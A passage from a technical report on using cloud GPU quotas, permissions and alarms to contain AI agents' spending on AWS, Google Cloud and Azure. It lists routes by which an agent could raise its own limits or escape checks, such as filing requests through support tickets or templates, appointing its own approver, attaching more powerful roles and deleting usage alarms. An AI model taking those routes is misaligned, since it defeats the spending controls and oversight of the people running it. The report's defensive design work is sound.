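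The danger of this growth depends on the interval between increases, which isn't published. With one increase a day, the script would use about 37,600 GPU-hours in the first ten days, compared with 19,200 under a fixed quota of 80, and would be running 312 GPUs on the eleventh day. With one increase a week, the same growth would take ten weeks, and the company would probably have seen at least two monthly bills by then.

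Small GPU quotas are much harder to raise with the adjuster. If a project had a quota of eight and one eight-GPU machine, the first increase would bring the quota to nine, which isn't enough for a second machine. Usage would stay at eight while the quota rose to ten or eleven, and the adjuster would probably stop because usage was no longer close to the limit.

When the script stops, the quota doesn't return to 80, because the adjuster only requests increases. An agent that later makes a mistake in that project could launch 39 machines at once.

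### Whether the provider's review tests the customer's intent

Google considers something like intent when it reviews requests for abuse. Its criteria for project quotas include past penalties and the resources that "most legitimate customers use". Google also uses prepayment and length of service to judge whether a customer is likely to pay. None of these criteria show whether the customer wants the particular increase that its agent has requested.

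If a request for a small increase contains only the service, the quota and a number, AWS can't tell what the increase is for. For GPU machines, AWS recommends streamlining the request by describing the use case, including the instance types and whether they will run in parallel. A support employee can judge whether that description is plausible. But an agent that has misjudged its task might honestly describe, in detail, a job that doesn't need four GPU machines, and the employee would have little reason to question it.

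A customer can also use the new quota for a different job from the one described in the request, because a P quota covers both old and new chips. In one of AWS's examples, a customer replaces two older 96-vCPU machines with one 192-vCPU machine that has B200 chips. If the older machines have A100s, the switch would raise the hourly cost from about $24 to $99 at July 2026 US prices for Capacity Blocks. On-demand prices differ, but both setups would use the same 192 vCPUs of quota.

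The failed requests for one or a few GPUs suggest that a harmless purpose isn't enough to get quota either. A new customer who wants to spend $35 a month can get an automatic refusal, while an agent in an account with years of paid bills may get hundreds of extra vCPUs without anyone reading its request. Both decisions make sense if the provider is mainly worried about unpaid bills and scarce hardware.

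The same criteria could help someone who has stolen an established company's credentials. The account's age, usage and payment record all belong to the company, so an automated check that relied on them would probably approve the request.

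## Should an agent be able to request or approve higher quotas?

Launching machines and asking for more quota require different permissions, so a company can let an agent do one without the other. Four powers matter here:

- reading quotas and usage
- filing a request for an increase
- turning on auto-adjustment, after which the provider's own system files requests
- approving a request inside the company before it goes to the provider

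Approval here means the customer's own decision to support a request. The provider still decides whether to grant it, and can refuse even if everyone in the company supports it.

### The permissions behind each power

The AWS names below all begin with "servicequotas:".

| Power | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | GetServiceQuota, ListServiceQuotas and similar | cloudquotas.quotas.get, serviceusage.quotas.get | Microsoft.Quota/quotas/read |
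| File | RequestServiceQuotaIncrease | cloudquotas.quotas.update, serviceusage.quotas.update | Microsoft.Quota/quotas/write |
| Turn on auto-adjustment | StartAutoManagement, UpdateAutoManagement | cloudquotas.quotas.update | No separate permission found |
| Approve inside the company | None | None | None |

AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Service Quotas* lists requesting a quota increase and managing auto-adjustment as separate permissions. An administrator can limit the request permission to one quota in one region, so an agent could request more Standard vCPUs but not more P vCPUs. The auto-adjustment permission can't be limited this way. Anyone with UpdateAutoManagement can also edit the list of quotas that the company has excluded from auto-adjustment.

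According to Google Cloud's *Quota adjuster*, turning the adjuster on or off requires cloudquotas.quotas.update, the same permission needed to request a quota increase through the API. This permission also covers decreases, so an agent allowed to lower its own quota can also request an increase.

Azure has two interfaces for filing quota requests. The older one uses the permission Microsoft.Capacity/resourceProviders/locations/serviceLimits/write, and an administrator who blocks only the newer interface may leave the older one open.

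Cloud providers don't offer a permission for approving quota requests inside a customer's company, because each company runs that step itself. An agent can still gain the power to approve requests by accident. Google Cloud suggests that customers store their quota settings as code in a version control system. If a company's software files a quota request whenever someone merges a change to those settings, an agent that can merge its own changes can approve its own requests.

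Reading is the least risky of the four, but it can expose more than quotas. In October 2025 AWS expanded its read-only quota policy to support automatic management. According to AWS's *Service Quotas* (2026), the policy now also lets its holder list the account's email contacts and Slack channels. An agent that can read quotas in every region can find where quota is unused, although it could also learn this by attempting launches.

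### Broad roles that include the right to file

Companies often give an agent a broad role because a narrow one takes time to write. The table shows which roles also let the agent ask for more quota.

| Role or policy | Read | File | Turn on auto-adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS ServiceQuotasReadOnlyAccess | Yes | No | No |
| AWS ServiceQuotasFullAccess | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AWS AdministratorAccess | Yes | Yes | Yes |
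| Google Cloud Service Usage Viewer or Consumer | Yes | No | No |
| Google Cloud Service Usage Admin or Cloud Quotas Admin | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google Cloud Owner, Editor or Quota Administrator | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Azure Quota Request Operator | Yes | Yes | Not applicable |
| Azure Contributor or Owner | Yes | Probably | Not applicable |

AWS's AdministratorAccess policy allows every action in an account, including requesting higher quotas. PowerUserAccess, another common choice for developers, mainly excludes managing users and organizations, so it should allow quota requests too.

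According to Google Cloud, a company that gives an agent the platform's Editor role so that it can create machines also lets it change quotas. This is easier to overlook with the Service Usage Admin role, which contains both update permissions. Google Cloud's *Service Usage roles and permissions* describes it only as a role for enabling, disabling and inspecting services and consuming quota. An administrator could easily grant it to an agent that only needs to enable a service in a new project.

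The entry for Azure's Contributor role is an inference from a copy of Microsoft's role list, *Built in roles*. The list says Contributor grants "full access to manage all resources", with exceptions such as assigning roles, and does not include quota requests among them.

AWS's full-access policy also lets its holder delete usage alarms, so an agent with that policy could raise a quota and remove the alarm that would have warned somebody.

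### Support tickets, templates and shared quota

An agent that isn't allowed to file quota requests may still be able to seek a higher quota through a support ticket. Microsoft recommends opening one when Azure's quota API refuses an increase. The Quota Request Operator role allows this, but so do other roles. An April 2024 copy of Microsoft's *Azure built-in roles for Management and governance* shows that Automation Contributor, a role for managing automated tasks, could create and update support tickets. An agent with that role could ask Microsoft's staff for more quota even if it couldn't use the quota API.

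When someone requests a higher quota at AWS, Service Quotas can open a support case using its own role. An agent that can file requests therefore doesn't need support permissions for its request to reach AWS's staff.

A company that uses AWS Organizations, the service for managing many accounts together, can create a quota request template. The template holds up to ten quotas, and AWS requests them for every new account in the organization but not for existing ones. An agent that can edit the template and create accounts could therefore trigger quota requests without filing any itself. If it entered a P quota of 384 vCPUs and opened five accounts, the requests would total 1,920 vCPUs, though AWS would still decide on each one.

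Google's closest equivalent is a newer feature that lets its quota adjuster work across whole folders and organizations. It has been available as a preview since January 30, 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Quotas release notes*. An agent with the update permission at the organization level could turn on the adjuster for all the company's eligible projects with one command.

On Azure, an agent may be able to raise a subscription's quota without a new decision by Microsoft. Microsoft's *Azure Quota Groups* describes how customers with an Enterprise Agreement can move unused quota between subscriptions "without needing approvals". For example, an Enterprise subscription with a quota of 350 cores is 34 short of the 384 needed for four 96-core machines. An agent with the two required roles, GroupQuota Request Operator and Quota Request Operator, could move 34 unused cores from another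 subscription and make room for the fourth machine, if the regional total allowed it. Microsoft does review requests to increase the group's total, with the same checks as for a single subscription, according to its *Submit an Azure Quota Group limit increase request*.

### The case for letting agents file

Google Cloud argues that its quota adjuster prevents outages by requesting increases early. The same argument could apply to an agent that watches usage and requests an increase before the quota runs out. The argument is persuasive for production services. If an online shop needs more machines on a Saturday and the only engineer allowed to request them is on holiday, customers will notice. It is less persuasive for the fine-tuning job, which a refusal would only delay. An agent also has to make its request well ahead, since AWS can take a couple of days to put an increase into effect.

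Filing quota requests by hand also takes time. Microsoft's *Automating quota management with Azure Quota REST API* argues that slow manual tasks delay a customer's operations and make them less flexible. At AWS, a company that wants to raise three quotas in ten accounts and four regions has to file 120 requests. However, an engineer could read the list once and send all 120 with a short script, which would save the time without letting an agent choose the values.

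The provider still checks ordinary quota requests, as supporters can point out, but it mainly checks its own supply of hardware and the customer's record. It cannot know whether the company wants the increase, and it makes no new check when quota moves within an Azure group.

### The case against

A quota is most useful when the agent is wrong, and an agent that is wrong about its task will probably also be wrong about how much quota it needs. Suppose the agent misreads the size of a dataset and concludes that it needs 40 GPU machines instead of four. It will request quota for 40 and sincerely explain why, so the mistake that the quota would have stopped leads to a request to raise it. Stolen credentials cause a similar problem, because the thief can use them both to run machines and to request a higher quota.

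A higher quota increases the possible loss, even if nobody in the company chose the old one.

Automated approval can also leave little time to object. A sample log in AWS's guide, dated January 24, 2022, shows an increase from five to ten IP addresses approved about two minutes after a user requested it. A manager alerted to the request would have had only that long to object. The risk is greater for ordinary vCPUs in an established account than for IP addresses, which are cheap, or for GPUs in a new account, where customers have reported being refused even one.

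A higher quota also stays in place after the job that needed it ends. The request described in AWS's *RequestServiceQuotaIncrease* (2019) has no field for an end date. Azure's quota API rejects requests to reduce a quota. Google Cloud accepts them, but someone has to remember to submit one.

Small requests can add up to a large increase. Microsoft advises customers to request increases of 10% to 20% at a time, partly because this improves the chances of approval. Someone who saw only the latest request might not notice that four 20% increases had doubled the quota.

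### Designs in between

**The agent drafts the request and a person files it.** The agent needs only read access. Its draft would give the quota, region, current usage, new value, reason and a date when the quota can be lowered again. The reason can go in the justification field of a Google Cloud request, but a company on AWS has to keep it in its own records. The company should also record that an agent wrote the draft, because AWS's log will show only the person who filed it.

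This design resolves most of the objections, provided the person checks something the agent didn't write, such as the size of the dataset or the budget for the job. A manager who receives ten drafts a day may stop checking. The design also does little to help the online shop on a Saturday, unless somebody is on call.

**The agent may request increases up to a preset ceiling, for a limited time.** Google Cloud can enforce the ceiling. According to its *Use custom organization policies*, a company's rules can refer to the service, the quota and the requested value, so a company could block any request for more than 16 H100s. Google introduced this feature as a preview in May 2025. It works only if the agent can't edit the organization's policies.

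AWS's permissions can restrict which quotas an agent asks to raise, but not how large an increase it requests. To cap the amount, a company using AWS would need a small program that holds the permission to file requests, receives the agent's requests and forwards only those below a ceiling. The ceiling should be a fixed number, unlike the doubling rule in AWS's quota skill for agents.

With a ceiling of 384 P vCPUs, the agent could go from 256 to 384 and run its four machines, but not a fifth. The company should then plan for a possible loss at 384 vCPUs, since the agent can request that increase at any time and AWS may approve it. In that respect, the design resembles setting the quota to 384. Its main advantage is the time limit, which requires a person or program to lower the quota afterwards. On Azure, where the API rejects reductions, an expiry date can end the agent's permission to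 request increases but can't undo one already granted.

**A separate identity approves the request.** The agent sends its request to an internal queue, and only another identity can submit it to the provider. The approver might be a person, a program with fixed rules or a second agent. A second agent is the weakest choice if it reads only what the first one wrote, because the same false claim could convince both. The separation also fails if the requesting agent can get the approver's permissions. On Google Cloud, for example, a project Owner can assign the Quota Administrator role to others, so an agent with the Owner role could appoint a new approver.

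Requiring a person to file quota requests makes sense for GPUs, because a training job can usually wait until morning and a mistake can be expensive. For ordinary vCPUs in accounts that run production services, it makes more sense to let the agent file requests up to a fixed ceiling, because a night's delay may do more harm than a few extra machines.

### What the providers recommend

AWS's 2026 guide recommends giving each user only the permissions needed for the job and warns that AWS's ready-made policies may grant more. By this standard, an agent that only needs to check its quota should get the read-only policy instead of full access.

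The providers' documentation also includes the opposing view that software should file requests. Microsoft says customers should assign the Quota Request Operator role to the applications that perform quota operations, and that a program should request an increase when usage passes a target. Google Cloud suggests similar programs. This advice suits a script that applies a fixed rule better than it suits an agent that decides for itself what it needs.

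The quota skills that Microsoft and AWS offer for agents don't always require an agent to ask before it files a quota request, but AWS's agent tool for startups does.

Azure can reject a quota request with the error "MFA required", which means the requester must sign in using multi-factor authentication, with a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone. This shows only that somebody signed in, and doesn't require a person to approve the request itself. If an agent works in a session that a developer has already opened this way, its request would probably go through without the developer seeing it.

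### An example policy for AWS

The following policy, in plain pseudocode, lets an agent read quotas and denies it the other three powers.

```
policy for the role "agent"

allow:
    servicequotas    Get*, List*, StartQuotaUtilizationReport
    cloudwatch       reading usage figures

deny, even if another policy allows it:
    servicequotas    every other action
    support          creating cases or replying to them
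    sts              taking on the role "quota-approver"
    iam              changing any user, role or policy
```

In AWS, an explicit denial overrides any permission, so the policy works even if the agent's role also has AdministratorAccess. The policy denies every Service Quotas action except reads, rather than listing the dangerous ones. A policy written in the summer of 2025 that denied only RequestServiceQuotaIncrease would not have blocked the automatic management actions AWS launched that October. StartQuotaUtilizationReport is exempt from the denial because, despite its name, it only produces a usage report.

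The last two denials stop the agent from becoming the approver or rewriting its own policy. The company must also prevent the agent from merging changes in the system where approvals are recorded. An AWS policy can't do that.

Even with this policy, quotas can rise without a request from the agent. If auto-adjustment is already on, the agent can cause an increase by using most of a quota. The administrator can exclude the P quota from auto-adjustment, and the policy prevents the agent from reversing that. AWS also raises some On-Demand quotas based on usage, without any request that the policy could block.

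The policy covers only one role, so if the agent can launch a machine with a more powerful role attached, it can send the quota request from that machine. The administrator would have to restrict which roles the agent may attach and look for other credentials it can reach. Other accounts need the same denials.

The policy also does not reduce the account's existing quotas in any region. And the agent could ask a colleague to file a request, and the colleague might agree without asking why.

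## Setting quotas below the provider's defaults

A policy that stops an agent from raising quotas leaves the existing ones in place, and in an older account these may be far larger than the agent needs. Google Cloud lets customers lower a quota themselves, while AWS customers must ask support staff to do it. On Azure, customers with an enterprise contract can move quota out of an agent's subscription and into a shared pool.

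### Google Cloud's manual caps

To lower a quota, an administrator opens the Quotas & System Limits page in Google's web console, selects the quota, chooses Edit, enters a smaller number and submits the form. Google Cloud calls a value below the default a quota override, and warns that some services don't allow one. Compute Engine has allowed overrides since at least 2018. In *Resource quota limit decrease on a GCP project*, apekshit... (2018) asked whether a CPU quota of 2,500 could be lowered to 10 to prevent unauthorized use, and Google's support staff replied that the customer could do this in the console.

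A program can set a cap through Google's quota API by giving a "preferred value". According to Google Cloud, this can be lower than the value Google has approved, so a company with approval for 80 H100s can hold a project at eight. A preference can be changed but not deleted. Setting one for a single region doesn't change the quotas in other regions. For GPUs, the administrator should be able to cover every region with a single cap on the global quota, "GPUs (all regions)".

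Google's quota adjuster doesn't request increases for manually capped quotas, so an agent can't raise a cap by using up its quota. But anyone with the Quota Administrator role can remove the cap by filtering the list for quotas with an override, opening the override, ticking a box and choosing "Reset value". Entering a number at or above the default also removes it.

Restoring a lowered quota is probably quick, because the console lets customers raise a quota directly up to a stated number and requires an application only above that. This helps an engineer who needs the capacity back, but an agent with permission to change quotas could also raise the cap this way. Google's instructions don't give a time for a new cap to take effect, so the administrator should check the value in force before relying on it.

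### Lowering a quota through AWS Support

AWS customers cannot lower a quota themselves. AWS's tutorial *Request a Quota Increase with Service Quotas* (last updated in 2023) tells customers to enter a value greater than the current one. The API enforces the same rule. Classmethod's *I Tried Lowering the Overage Limit for Kiro (Enterprise Contract)* (2026) reports that entering a smaller value returns the error "You must provide a quota value greater than the current quota value".

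On July 13, 2026, Classmethod opened a support case asking AWS to lower a quota from $420 to $200. The quota limits extra charges on each subscription to Kiro, AWS's AI coding tool. The request gave the quota's code, the region, both values and the reason. AWS resolved the case three days later, and the quota was then $200. This quota is set in dollars, and a request to lower one set in EC2 machines might take more or less time.

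The reply in *decrease sagemaker service quota limit*, a thread on AWS's forum, recommends the same route for SageMaker, AWS's machine-learning service. For EC2, Trend Micro's *Account Instance Limit*, a guide first published in 2016, recommends opening a support case when an account has more than 50 instances across all regions. A company following this advice today should request a limit in vCPUs, since AWS no longer counts On-Demand instances individually.

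Companies that manage quotas in code may not notice when an attempt to lower one fails. Gruntwork's *Request AWS Quota Increase* documents a module for Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud resources from text files. If the file requests a quota of 25 when the current quota is 30, the module makes no request and returns 30 in its output. Removing the module doesn't lower the quota either. An administrator who lowered the number in the file and didn't read the output could believe the agent had less quota than it did.

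An account can also end up with more quota than its owner requested. In 2019, Cloudsoft asked AWS to raise one account's Standard quota from 5 vCPUs to 100, and AWS raised it to 640. By contrast, a user in *Account Verification issue with new accounts joined under existing AWS Organization* couldn't create even one distribution in CloudFront, AWS's service for delivering web content. The user needed only one, but the console rejected any request below the published default of 200. If EC2 works the same way, the owner of the Indian account with 1 vCPU would have to request at least 5 to run a machine that needs 2.

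After AWS lowers a quota, anyone with permission to request increases can ask for the old value back. AWS may approve a small increase automatically, so undoing a cut that took days to make could take only minutes.

A low quota is also more likely to trigger AWS's auto-adjustment, which requests an increase when usage passes 80%. An agent that keeps two 2-vCPU machines running under a quota of 4 vCPUs always uses 100% of it, so auto-adjustment would soon request an increase unless the administrator excludes that quota. AWS also raises quotas on its own based on usage, which could undo the cut as well.

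A company that can't wait for Support could block GPU machine types with a permissions policy, disable the regions it doesn't use, or give the agent a new account with low default quotas.

### Azure's quota groups

Azure's quota API rejects requests to lower a quota, but an administrator can reduce a subscription's quota by transferring cores from it to a quota group. The group holds a shared allowance of cores for each region and machine family, which the administrator distributes among the company's subscriptions. According to Microsoft, Azure still checks each deployment against the subscription's own quota, so an agent can't use the group's cores until somebody allocates them to its subscription.

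In an example from Microsoft, a customer moves 10 cores from a subscription into the group. The group's report then shows an allocation of −10 for that subscription. When the customer requests a group limit of 50, Microsoft adds only 40 because the group already has 10. The customer can then distribute all 50.

Suppose an agent needs only six of the 350 D-series cores that its subscription has by Enterprise default. The administrator could move the other 344 into the group. The agent would still have 350 cores in the E series and in every other family with that default, so the administrator would have to repeat the transfer for each family in each region. Only unused cores can move, and machines that the agent has shut down but not deleted still count as used, so someone has to delete them first.

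A person with the two quota group roles can move the cores back without a new decision by Microsoft, so the company could keep the agent's subscription at or near zero, add cores for a test and take them back afterwards. Microsoft's guide recommends returning a subscription's quota to the group when a project ends but keeping the subscription, because the subscription retains any approval to use restricted regions and zones. A later transfer would fail without that approval.

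Quota groups are available only to subscriptions under an Enterprise Agreement or the enterprise form of the Microsoft Customer Agreement. In practice, this means a pay-as-you-go customer can't go below the default of 20 cores per region unless Microsoft support agrees to lower it.

### Working out how low to go

Suppose an agent needs at most two small machines and one GPU machine for tests. Its quota should cover that peak, plus any replacement that starts before the old machine has stopped. If each machine has v vCPUs, n is the largest number the agent needs at once, and r is the number of replacements that may overlap with them, the quota is

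Q = v × (n + r)

The figures in the table are based on a small machine with two vCPUs and a GPU machine with four, the size of AWS's g4dn.xlarge. On Google Cloud, the GPU machine has one L4 chip and needs no CPU quota.

| Quota | Peak need | With one replacement |
|---|---|---|
| vCPUs for the small machines, any provider | 4 | 6 |
| vCPUs for the GPU machine, AWS or Azure | 4 | 8 |
| L4 GPUs, Google Cloud | 1 | 2 |

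The agent doesn't need quota for the overlap if it stops the old machine (or, on Azure, deletes it) before starting the new one, but this leaves a short gap. A gap does little harm to a GPU test, so a quota of four GPU vCPUs, or one L4, is enough, and it prevents the agent from running two GPU machines at once in that region. If the small machines run something that should stay up during a replacement, their quota should be 6.

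On Azure, these numbers are well below the defaults, although the regional total must be at least 10 to cover both families. In a new AWS account, a Standard quota of 6 is one more than the default, so the company would have to request an increase. Given Cloudsoft's 640, it should probably check how much AWS actually grants.

A margin of 10% makes no difference to an agent this small. Ten percent on top of 6 vCPUs is 6.6, and even a quota of 7 has room for only three 2-vCPU machines. For the GPU machine, 4.4 vCPUs still means one machine. The number of machines that fit is

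⌊Q ÷ v⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. One more small machine would take a margin of 33%, and one more GPU machine a margin of 100%. With identical machines, 10% adds a whole machine only when the quota already covers at least ten. For a small agent, it is clearer to decide how many spare machines to allow, which may be none, and then convert that number into vCPUs.

If the agent uses different machine types at different times, the quota only needs to cover the largest job. AWS gives the example of a customer who wants five P machines with eight vCPUs each and one with 96, and recommends requesting the total, 136. An agent that never ran both jobs together would need only 96. But that quota would also let it run 12 of the smaller machines at once. Similarly, a Standard quota of 6 doesn't restrict the agent to small machines, since it could run one with four vCPUs and another with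 two.

### The costs of a low quota

If the quota allows only three small machines, the agent's fourth launch fails even when its user has a good reason for it. In an account used only for tests, that may delay work by an afternoon, or by a couple of days if AWS has to approve an increase. The harm can be much greater in an account that also runs production services.

Cloudsoft recommended asking AWS to cut quotas to zero for every machine family and region that a company doesn't plan to use soon, as a precaution against stolen credentials. Suppose a company does this and runs its online shop in one region. If that region fails, the company can't restart the shop in a region where its quota is zero until AWS raises the quota, so the shop may stay closed for a couple of days.

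The backup region therefore needs a quota of at least 40 vCPUs at all times, and an agent working in the same account can use all 40. In a shared account, the quota can't go below the most that production might need, even if the agent needs much less. A separate account, project or subscription for the agent avoids this conflict. With an Azure quota group, the company can also keep emergency cores outside the agent's subscription and move them without a support ticket, as long as somebody is available to do it.

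Lowering quotas also takes work. An administrator who wants to restrict Standard, G and P machines on AWS, both On-Demand and Spot, must change six quotas in each region. For ten regions, that means requesting 60 changes through support cases and checking each one afterwards. Cloudsoft also recommended reviewing the limits regularly.

A company that gives up a large quota for P instances at AWS might not get it back during a GPU shortage. Cloudsoft wrote in 2019 that quotas are "easy to increase if you change your mind", but that is doubtful for GPUs now, when some customers can't get quota for even one. Google's caps seem easier to reverse because the customer sets them below a value that Google has already approved.

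### Machines that are already running

Google Cloud doesn't say what happens when a customer cuts a quota below current use. Existing machines would probably keep running, because the quota check applies only to new requests. New launches would fail until usage fell far enough to fit them within the new quota.

Suppose the agent is running two 96-vCPU machines on AWS, and the company has AWS cut its P quota from 256 vCPUs to 96. Both machines keep running. If one crashes, the agent can't replace it, because the other already fills the quota. If the agent stops both overnight, it can restart only one in the morning. A production service in the same position would lose capacity each time a machine failed, perhaps days later, when the engineers on duty might not connect the lost capacity to the quota cut.

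Lowering the quota during an emergency is therefore of little use. Somebody has to shut down the machines to stop the spending, and should revoke the agent's credentials first so that it can't start more within the new limit.

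## Quota usage metrics and alarms as early warning

Before anyone can shut down an agent's machines, somebody has to notice that they are running. Billing data can take a day to show a launch, but all three providers also publish how much of each quota an account is using, and those figures can be only minutes old. The usual signal is utilization,

U = usage ÷ applied quota

which a company has to calculate separately for each quota in each region. Two 96-vCPU machines make U 75% under a P quota of 256 vCPUs, but only 24% in the account where Cloudsoft found a quota of 804.

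### Alarms on level, change and duration

A level alarm fires when U passes a set percentage, and a rate-of-change alarm fires when usage rises by a set amount within a short time. A duration alarm fires when a quota has been in use for longer than any job should take. The table shows how each would work with a P quota of 804 vCPUs and no other P machines running.

| What the agent does | Usage above 80% | Rise of 192 vCPUs in ten minutes | In use for 12 hours |
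|---|---|---|---|
| Launches four 96-vCPU machines at once | No (48%) | Yes | Only if one runs that long |
| Launches one machine a day and never stops any | On the seventh day | No | On the first day |
| Forgets one machine for a month | No (12%) | No | On the first day |

The duration alarm catches the most here, but it also fires for every legitimate job that runs longer than 12 hours. In an account where colleagues train models around the clock, it would stay on all the time.

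CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, can handle all three. AWS's *Amazon usage metrics* suggests using its anomaly detection for sudden changes. To track duration, a customer can set an alarm to go off only after twelve one-hour readings in a row above zero. AWS re:Post's *Understanding CloudWatch Alarm Evaluation* explains that CloudWatch checks most alarms once a minute, but only once an hour if they cover more than a day of readings.

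### Alarms at AWS

CloudWatch collects quota usage every minute, according to AWS's *CloudWatch usage metrics*. For EC2, it reports the number of vCPUs running under each quota it covers. The formula for an alarm comes from AWS's *Visualizing your service quotas and setting alarms*:

m1 / SERVICE_QUOTA(m1) × 100

Here m1 is the usage figure, and SERVICE_QUOTA returns the matching quota. In AWS's example, the alarm sends a message when the result is greater than 80.

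That threshold doesn't suit a new account. With a Standard quota of 5 vCPUs, one xlarge machine or two large ones use 4 vCPUs, which is exactly 80%, so the alarm doesn't go off even though the account has no room for another large machine. A threshold of 79% would fix this.

The EC2 usage figures also have gaps. AWS lists them for On-Demand Standard, F, G, Inf, P and X instances, but not for Trn, DL or any Spot Instances. An agent that filled a Spot quota with GPU machines would not trigger an alarm on the On-Demand figure.

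Companies with many accounts may not be able to manage all their alarms centrally. AWS's instructions for quota alarms say a monitoring account can set them for linked accounts, but another AWS page says SERVICE_QUOTA doesn't work in cross-account alarms. The two pages may describe different ways of linking accounts. Setting the alarm inside each account avoids the problem.

AWS's other warning system is Service Quotas Automatic Management, which sends notices when usage reaches 80% and 95% of a quota. Customers can't change these thresholds. They have to turn the feature on in each region, and AWS says it can take up to 24 hours to start monitoring. It repeats the notice every 24 hours while usage stays above 80%, or every six hours once it reaches 95%.

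In the mode that also adjusts quotas automatically, AWS requests an increase when usage reaches 80% of a quota, and its feature table shows no usage notice at that point. However, *Reducing quota management workload with Service Quotas' automated management* (Matsuo, 2025) describes a Slack message sent after usage reached 80% in this mode. The message didn't name the quota, so Matsuo had to look it up in another AWS dashboard. An engineer can't tell from such a message whether the agent has launched GPU machines or created too many firewall rules.

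### Whether a direct CloudWatch alarm is faster

AWS says its Service Quotas notices typically arrive within an hour, but they took one to three hours in Wittig's January 2026 test. In Matsuo's test, AWS reacted within minutes when usage first reached 80%, raising the quota from 10 to 11, but took several hours to react when usage then reached 100%. Wittig tested a quota for AppSync and Matsuo tested one for AWS's web firewall, so EC2 quotas might behave differently.

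A direct CloudWatch alarm should be much faster. In an example from AWS re:Post, usage jumps at 10:00 and the reading for the first minute arrives at 10:02. An alarm that needs three high readings in a row fires at 10:04, and one that needs a single reading would fire at 10:02. The example covers alarms in general, and nobody seems to have published a timing comparison for an EC2 quota.

AWS re:Post recommends requiring two high readings out of three for most alarms, so that a brief spike doesn't set them off. This matters less for a count of vCPUs, because even a brief rise means someone has launched machines. A single high reading is therefore a reasonable trigger for a GPU quota alarm.

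### Alarms at Google Cloud and Azure

Google Cloud users can create a simple alert from the quota page in the console, or a query-based alert that covers many quotas at once. Google Cloud's *Chart and monitor quota metrics* includes an example alert that triggers when CPU usage passes 75% of the quota in any region.

It is less clear how quickly such an alert would arrive. Google's example for one allocation quota uses a one-day (1,440-minute) window, which Google says matches how often the metric is sampled. Usage must then stay high for another day before the alert fires. But Coop's *Automating GCP quota monitoring across multiple projects* reports new data every 5 to 15 minutes. The interval may depend on the quota, since Google Cloud's *Set up quota alerts and monitoring* mentions that some metrics report only once a day. An administrator could measure the delay by launching a cheap machine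 and timing how long the usage figure takes to change.

Coop built its monitoring after two failures, neither of which involved an AI agent. In May 2026 it exceeded a quota on network routes and received no alert. Google dropped some routes, and a couple of production services went down. Finding the cause took a long time because nothing pointed to a quota. In the other incident, disk usage grew from 900 GB to its limit of 1,000 GB during a software update, and nobody noticed until attempts to provision more started to fail.

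An alert on Google's general quota metrics would have missed the route quota, because Google reports some quotas through separate metrics for each service. Coop found more than 370 of these metrics across 28 services and wrote a script to generate alerts for them. Its system covers 300 projects, but each project must be added to it and have certain Google services enabled. An agent that created a project outside Coop's usual template could therefore run machines there without triggering an alert.

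Azure quota alerts trigger at 80% usage by default, and customers can change the threshold. Microsoft's *Create alerts for quotas* says Azure can evaluate an alert rule every 5, 10 or 15 minutes, and one rule can cover several quotas and regions. Near-real-time data is available only for compute quotas, but these include the regional total for Spot cores, which AWS's usage figures lack. Customers have to create the alerts themselves, and *Azure Quota Alerts (Preview)*, an August 2025 post on a Microsoft blog (rmmartins, 2025), said many companies were still not using them.

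| Alarm | Threshold | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, direct CloudWatch alarm | Customer's choice | About two to four minutes, in a general example |
| AWS, Service Quotas notice | 80% and 95% | Within an hour, according to AWS; one to three hours in Wittig's test |
| Google Cloud | Customer's choice | New data every 5 to 15 minutes, according to Coop; once a day for some quotas |
| Azure | Customer's choice, 80% by default | Checked every 5, 10 or 15 minutes |

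### The loss before a response

An alarm doesn't stop any machines, so its value depends on what happens next. If an agent fills a quota at once, the loss before the machines stop is

L = c × (d + h + s)

where c is the hourly cost of the machines that fill the quota, d the time until the alarm fires, h the time until a person acts on it, and s the time needed to shut the machines down.

The table compares a Standard quota of 5 vCPUs with a P quota of 384. The Standard quota has room for one m5.xlarge, at an assumed price of $0.20 an hour, close to its 2025 list price in Northern Virginia. The P quota has room for the agent's original four A100 machines or for two 192-vCPU B200 machines. At AWS's July 2026 US prices for Capacity Blocks, the four A100 machines cost $47.36 an hour in total and the two B200 machines cost $197.76. On-demand prices differ. The first three rows allow 30 minutes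 for a person to act and six minutes for the shutdown.

| Situation | Total delay | One m5.xlarge | Four A100 machines | Two B200 machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm after four minutes | 40 minutes | $0.13 | $32 | $132 |
| Alarm after three hours | 3.6 hours | $0.72 | $170 | $712 |
| Billing data after a day | 24.6 hours | $4.92 | $1,165 | $4,865 |
| Launch at 6 p.m. on Friday, action at 9 a.m. on Monday | 63.1 hours | $13 | $2,988 | $12,479 |

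The faster alarm saves $580 on the B200 machines when an engineer is on call, but it saves nothing over the weekend because nobody reads the message until Monday, whether it arrives after four minutes or three hours. AWS's *REL01-BP04 Monitor and manage quotas* lists setting quota alarms without a process for responding to them as a common mistake.

Under the small quota, a whole weekend of usage costs only about $13, so a faster alarm would make little difference. The P quota needs a person or program that can act at night.

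### False alarms and missed spending

An alarm set at a fixed usage level can be useless when usage is always high. Suppose a production service always uses 85% of a Standard quota, and the agent's machines raise this to 95%. A CloudWatch alarm set at 80% sends its message when usage first crosses the threshold, so it would have done so weeks earlier and would send nothing new. AWS Service Quotas would send reminders, but an engineer who has received one every day for a month will probably have stopped reading them. A rate-of-change alarm, or a fixed-level alarm at 90%, would catch the agent's launch.

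Some notices don't reflect new activity. AWS warns that when it starts monitoring another quota, customers may receive alerts even though their usage hasn't changed. A notice can also remain on the AWS dashboard for seven days after usage has fallen.

Very small quotas cause a different problem. If a Google Cloud project has a quota of one L4 GPU, utilization is either 0% or 100%, so an alarm on utilization can't give advance warning and fires every time the agent uses the GPU as asked. An alarm on how long the GPU has been in use is more useful. If the agent's tests never take more than two hours, an alarm after three hours would usually mean that the agent has left a machine running.

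Under a loose quota, an expensive machine may not trigger a level alarm. One B200 machine would cost $99 an hour but use only 24% of a P quota of 804 vCPUs. Replacing two A100 machines with it wouldn't change utilization. An administrator could instead set an alarm at a fixed number of vCPUs that the company could afford even if they all belonged to the most expensive machines in the family.

Other spending doesn't appear in the EC2 figures. According to AWS, Fargate, which runs software without the customer managing any machines, has its own vCPU usage metric, so an alarm on the EC2 metric doesn't cover it. The EC2 metric describes running instances, so it may not include unused Capacity Reservations. Storage has no vCPUs, and buying Reserved Instances doesn't change vCPU usage.

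### Refused requests as a signal

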